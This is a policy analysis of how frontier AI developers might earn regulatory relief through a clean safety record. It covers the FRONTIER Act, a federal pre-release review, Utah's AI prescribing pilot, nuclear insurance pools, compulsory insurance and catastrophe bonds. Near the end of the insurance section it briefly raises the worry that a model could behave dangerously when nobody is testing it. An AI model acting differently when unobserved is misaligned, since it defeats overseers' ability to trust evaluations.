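Raising the bill's coverage thresholds could lighten developers' duties further. At least every two years, a Commerce official would consider whether to raise the thresholds, taking into account training costs, inflation and improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing, but the official could only raise it. If the official raised it too far after a few years without incidents,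 Congress might have to pass a new law to reverse the mistake.

Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

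The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against this problem. Assessors would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and one could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a case for this protection, since few firms would take the job if one mistake could cost them $1 billion, but it leaves the license as the main thing an assessor can lose.

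By early September, the U.S. House of Representatives had only referred the FRONTIER Act to committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

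Its successor may be stricter. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written after Democrats won both chambers in November, predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill in early 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it.

### Federal review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary process for reviewing some models before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, starting with "trusted partners". The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

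Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government cleared a broad release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

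A model's capabilities trigger this review, so a developer with a long clean record has to go through it too. That seems right for hacking ability, since a record with weaker models provides little evidence about it.

Officials might still go easier on a developer they trust, for instance by finishing its review sooner. Outsiders can't check this because the White House has kept the rules secret. It finalized them in August but had not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and they were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed them in *The Many Open Questions*. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored rival release its own. A regulator that wanted to give faster reviews for good safety evidence would need to publish its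 criteria so that competitors could tell such relief from favoritism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

### What developers and their critics propose

On 29 September, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them and have a board committee at each company review the results. The accord suggests that Congress might later write these steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.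 The accord offers no relief for a good record, and because it is voluntary, it creates no legal duty that a regulator could relax.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each published a blueprint for federal law. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if government testers missed their deadline, which would benefit a careless developer as much as a careful one.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposes a better basis for relief. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be optional, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital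 could not recover its losses from the developer.

Ball's proposal would give relief to developers that pass an independent assessment. This requires more of them than the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, under which publishing a safety plan was nearly enough. Ball would use private bodies because he thinks they could update their standards faster than a legislature or an agency. These bodies could end up competing for developers' business by making certification easy, but Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax body's license.

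The harder problem with Ball's proposal is that legal protection removes a developer's legal reason to take precautions beyond those needed for certification. A developer that might have to pay for misuse has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, including precautions no regulator has thought of. The lost incentive is smaller for the worst catastrophes, because a bankrupt company could not pay for them anyway. It is larger for harms of a few hundred million dollars, which a frontier developer could pay for.

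The advocacy group ARI is more cautious. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could relax a technical standard if advances in safety justified it, but could never let the public's safety margin fall below the level set in the previous cycle. For example, it might let developers drop a filter if a new training method blocked at least as many attacks, but it could not do so just because no attack had succeeded lately.

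This is a good rule for relief, but it requires measuring the margin. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell whether it has risen slightly. The regulator would have to use something it can measure, such as how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards, and developers might then improve that measure at the expense of others.

ARI also wants government examiners to check every developer from the start, with permanent teams like those the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. Licensed private assessors could take over some of the work once enough of them exist. At first, the government would examine each developer alongside an assessor that the developer chose. Later, the developer would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning assessors. The government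 would also keep doing some examinations itself, so it could tell when private assessors were too lenient. Government examiners make mistakes too. For example, the FDIC's ratings of large banks were slow to reflect their decline before 2008.

### Staged relief in Utah

A Utah pilot expands regulatory relief as the safety record grows. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens in stages. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, assuming the physician finds no errors.

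| Patients | What the physician does | Upper bound on the error rate by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The record in this pilot is much better evidence than a clean record normally is, because the physician looks at every case and can find errors even when they cause no harm and nobody complains. If the system made a mistake in 1% of cases, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 patients without one. Utah also limits the harm the system could do by letting it choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

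Some uncertainty remains even about common errors. If the physician notices only half of the system's mistakes, the 500 reviews count as only 250, and the bound doubles to 1.2%. The physician may also miss problems that appear weeks later, such as a reaction to the treatment.

Five hundred patients are far too few to reveal rare errors. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases would have a 95% chance of a clean record after 500, and would then make about 100 such mistakes among a million patients. If the physician checked 20 cases a week, finding the first such mistake would take an average of 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. The weekly samples are better for catching a sudden decline. If an update to the system raised its error rate to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including an error.

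Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure drugs does not exempt the system from review when it starts renewing another class. A regulator could similarly review an AI agent's first few hundred actions in each new type of work. A good record there would justify less review for routine mistakes. It would not help the regulator assess the risk of a catastrophe that happens once in a million actions, and the regulator could not wait for one to happen to learn from it.

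### How nuclear insurers price a risk with few losses

Insurers have covered nuclear reactor accidents, a very rare kind of catastrophe, for nearly 70 years. When the American nuclear power industry began in the 1950s, it had no accident record, and no single insurer wanted to bear the cost of a reactor accident. Insurers therefore formed pools in which each took a small share of every plant's risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant owners to carry this insurance, and the government promised to cover further damage up to a limit.

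The pool that remains, American Nuclear Insurers, now sells $500 million of liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all American reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to over $16 billion. They pay only after such an accident, so no one has to estimate how often accidents happen to fund this second layer.

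The insurance pool does have to price the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put the average annual premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.3 million. Ignoring expenses, that would cover one $500 million loss every 385 years. The pool could not calculate this premium from its own losses. It sends engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It uses ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect its members. A plant with a better rating can pay a lower premium. The discount is based on what experts see inside the plant, which is much more informative than the absence of a meltdown.

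The liability pool's Industry Credit Rating Plan does reward years without losses. Most of each premium goes into a reserve for paying claims. About ten years later, the pool returns whatever is left to the plants, in proportion to what they paid in.

Suppose six AI developers had a plan like this and each put $30 million into the reserve for one year, for a total of $180 million. If nobody had a claim in the next ten years, each would get its $30 million back. If one developer caused $60 million in claims, $120 million would be left and each would get $20 million back, so the developer responsible would lose $10 million, the same as the other five.

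The refund therefore rewards the whole industry's record. This makes sense because the combined record of all developers is better evidence about a rare risk than one developer's record. The ten-year delay also gives slow harms time to appear. In the nuclear industry these include cancers from radiation, and an AI equivalent might be an attack that uses model weights stolen years earlier. The refund also returns any excess that policyholders paid because the insurer knew so little about the risk.

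The refund gives an individual company only a weak incentive to be careful. In the example, a developer pays for only a sixth of the claims it causes, and once the reserve is empty, it loses no more of its refund however large the disaster. Three Mile Island cost the pool about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, which would have used up a good part of the $180 million. A $1 billion AI catastrophe would exceed that amount several times over. Nuclear insurers rely on inspections for safety, and the refund does not reduce those inspections.

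### Would compulsory insurance make developers safer?

Cristian Trout thinks the frontier AI industry could copy much of this system. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm and when insurance just makes policyholders careless. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance and could gain from a legal requirement to buy it. But most of the argument comes from published economics and the history of other industries, so it does not depend on trusting Trout.

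The argument starts with judgment-proof companies, which could not pay for all the harm they might cause and so have too little reason to prevent the largest catastrophes. Competition and overconfidence can make this worse. An insurer that had to pay for part of the harm would want to charge careless developers more, inspect them and tell them how to prevent losses.

Trout does not expect an ordinary insurance market to do this unaided, and recommends a narrow requirement:

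- It would cover catastrophes and leave out routine claims, such as those over copyright or bad advice. Otherwise insurers might spend their effort on the common claims.
- It would encourage developers to form a mutual or use a specialized insurer, which could afford to hire experts in frontier AI.
- Developers could not satisfy it with a pure captive, an insurer that a single company owns to insure itself. A captive leaves the risk with the developer and has little reason to challenge it.

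In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would want the others to be careful. This has worked well in nuclear power. But most American utilities had their own service areas when they built that system, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a rival's engineer who inspected their security could learn valuable secrets. A mutual could hire its own inspectors to avoid this, but its members would still have to agree on how strict they should be.

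A mutual with six members would also have too little money to cover the largest catastrophes. If each contributed $1 billion, it could pay for a $1 billion catastrophe but only 6% of a $100 billion one. It would be badly exposed to a single attack that got past every member's safeguards. There is still a case for a mutual, because an insurer that could lose $6 billion has a strong reason to inspect its members. But it would have to rely on governments to deal with the largest losses.

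Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw lessons from cyber insurance, which many people once expected to improve companies' computer security. Cyber insurers have had trouble identifying which security measures prevent losses, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. They have often relied on questionnaires that customers fill in. An insurer that demands stronger security can also lose customers to less strict competitors.

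Cyber insurers also struggle to learn from attacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with the aftermath of cyberattacks. They found that companies often put lawyers in charge of the investigation to keep the findings confidential if anyone sued. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a report, and insurers could not learn what had gone wrong. AI developers would have the same reason to keep findings from an insurer, and more reason if a clean record lowered their premiums.

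Cyber insurance has had some successes. After ransomware claims jumped around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let employees log in with only a password. But they did this after paying many claims. An insurer of AI catastrophes could not learn that way, because the first claim might be for more money than it has.

Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, so one insurer could afford to study each of them closely. But it also changes fast and faces attackers who adapt, as computer security does. The disagreement is about whether an inspector can tell which safety practices prevent a catastrophe. Nuclear inspectors know a great deal about how reactors fail. AI inspectors can already judge some things, such as how well a company guards its weights, but they are much less able to judge whether a model would behave dangerously when nobody is testing it. A narrow insurance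 requirement therefore looks useful as an addition to safety rules, but it would be a poor reason to remove them. Trout has also written that insurance is no substitute for regulation.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers lack. They already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds, a market worth more than $50 billion in 2025. A bond usually works like this:

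1. Investors buy the bond, and their money goes into a separate account.
2. The insurer or company that wants protection pays them interest and an extra premium, typically for about three years.
3. If a specified disaster happens in that time, the money in the account goes to pay for it and the investors lose some or all of their investment.
4. If no such disaster happens, the investors get their money back.

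The money is set aside from the start, so it does not matter whether the developer could pay for the disaster. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil argue for using these bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Each developer's premium could also depend on how an independent assessor rated its safety.

A clean record would make little difference to the price of a catastrophe bond. Suppose a $500 million bond covers a catastrophe with a 1% annual probability, and investors want a premium of 5%, or $25 million a year. Only $5 million of that covers the expected loss. After three clean years, the gamma-Poisson estimate of that probability, with α = 1, falls from 1% to 0.97%, which would save the developer about $150,000 a year. The premium might fall by more for other reasons. After a quiet hurricane season, for example, investors have more money to put into new bonds and accept lower premiums,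 although hurricanes are no less likely. A regulator should therefore not take a cheaper AI bond as proof that AI has become safer.

An AI bond would also be harder to design than an earthquake bond. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude in a certain place. AI disasters have no such scale, and it could take years in court to establish whether a model caused one. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake rarely affects the stock market much. An AI catastrophe could lower AI companies' share prices at the same time, so investors would probably demand a higher premium.

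The market for bonds on cyberattacks, the existing risk most similar to AI risk, began with small sums. The insurer Axis sold the first such bond on the main bond market in 2023, for $75 million. A few AI bonds of that size would not cover even the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers have tried to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of policy, which applies to claims involving almost any use of AI.

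Other insurers sell policies made for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling similar cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a system first, and the policy can pay out if performance later drops well below the level measured in the test. Trout's employer checks AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. All three base their decisions on an assessment of the system, which makes sense for products too new to have a long record.

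These policies mainly cover businesses that sell or use AI against mistakes such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Frontier developers have little cover compared with the harm they might do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss.

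Insurance may not cover some of the most worrying cases at all. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. If a foreign government stole a model and used it to shut down a power grid, many victims' policies might not cover their losses.

### Discounts for a clean record alone

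Ordinary business insurers ask about past claims, commonly over about five years, and may offer a better price to a company with few claims. A frontier developer could get a discount on cover for routine lawsuits or minor data breaches, where five years of claims can be informative. The insurer would still consider the company's size, business and security.

No insurer appears to have published a clean-record discount on insurance for catastrophic AI losses, and hardly any such insurance exists. Nuclear insurance refunds come closest, but they depend on the whole industry's record. None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU reduces a developer's duties for going a number of years without a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act would not either.
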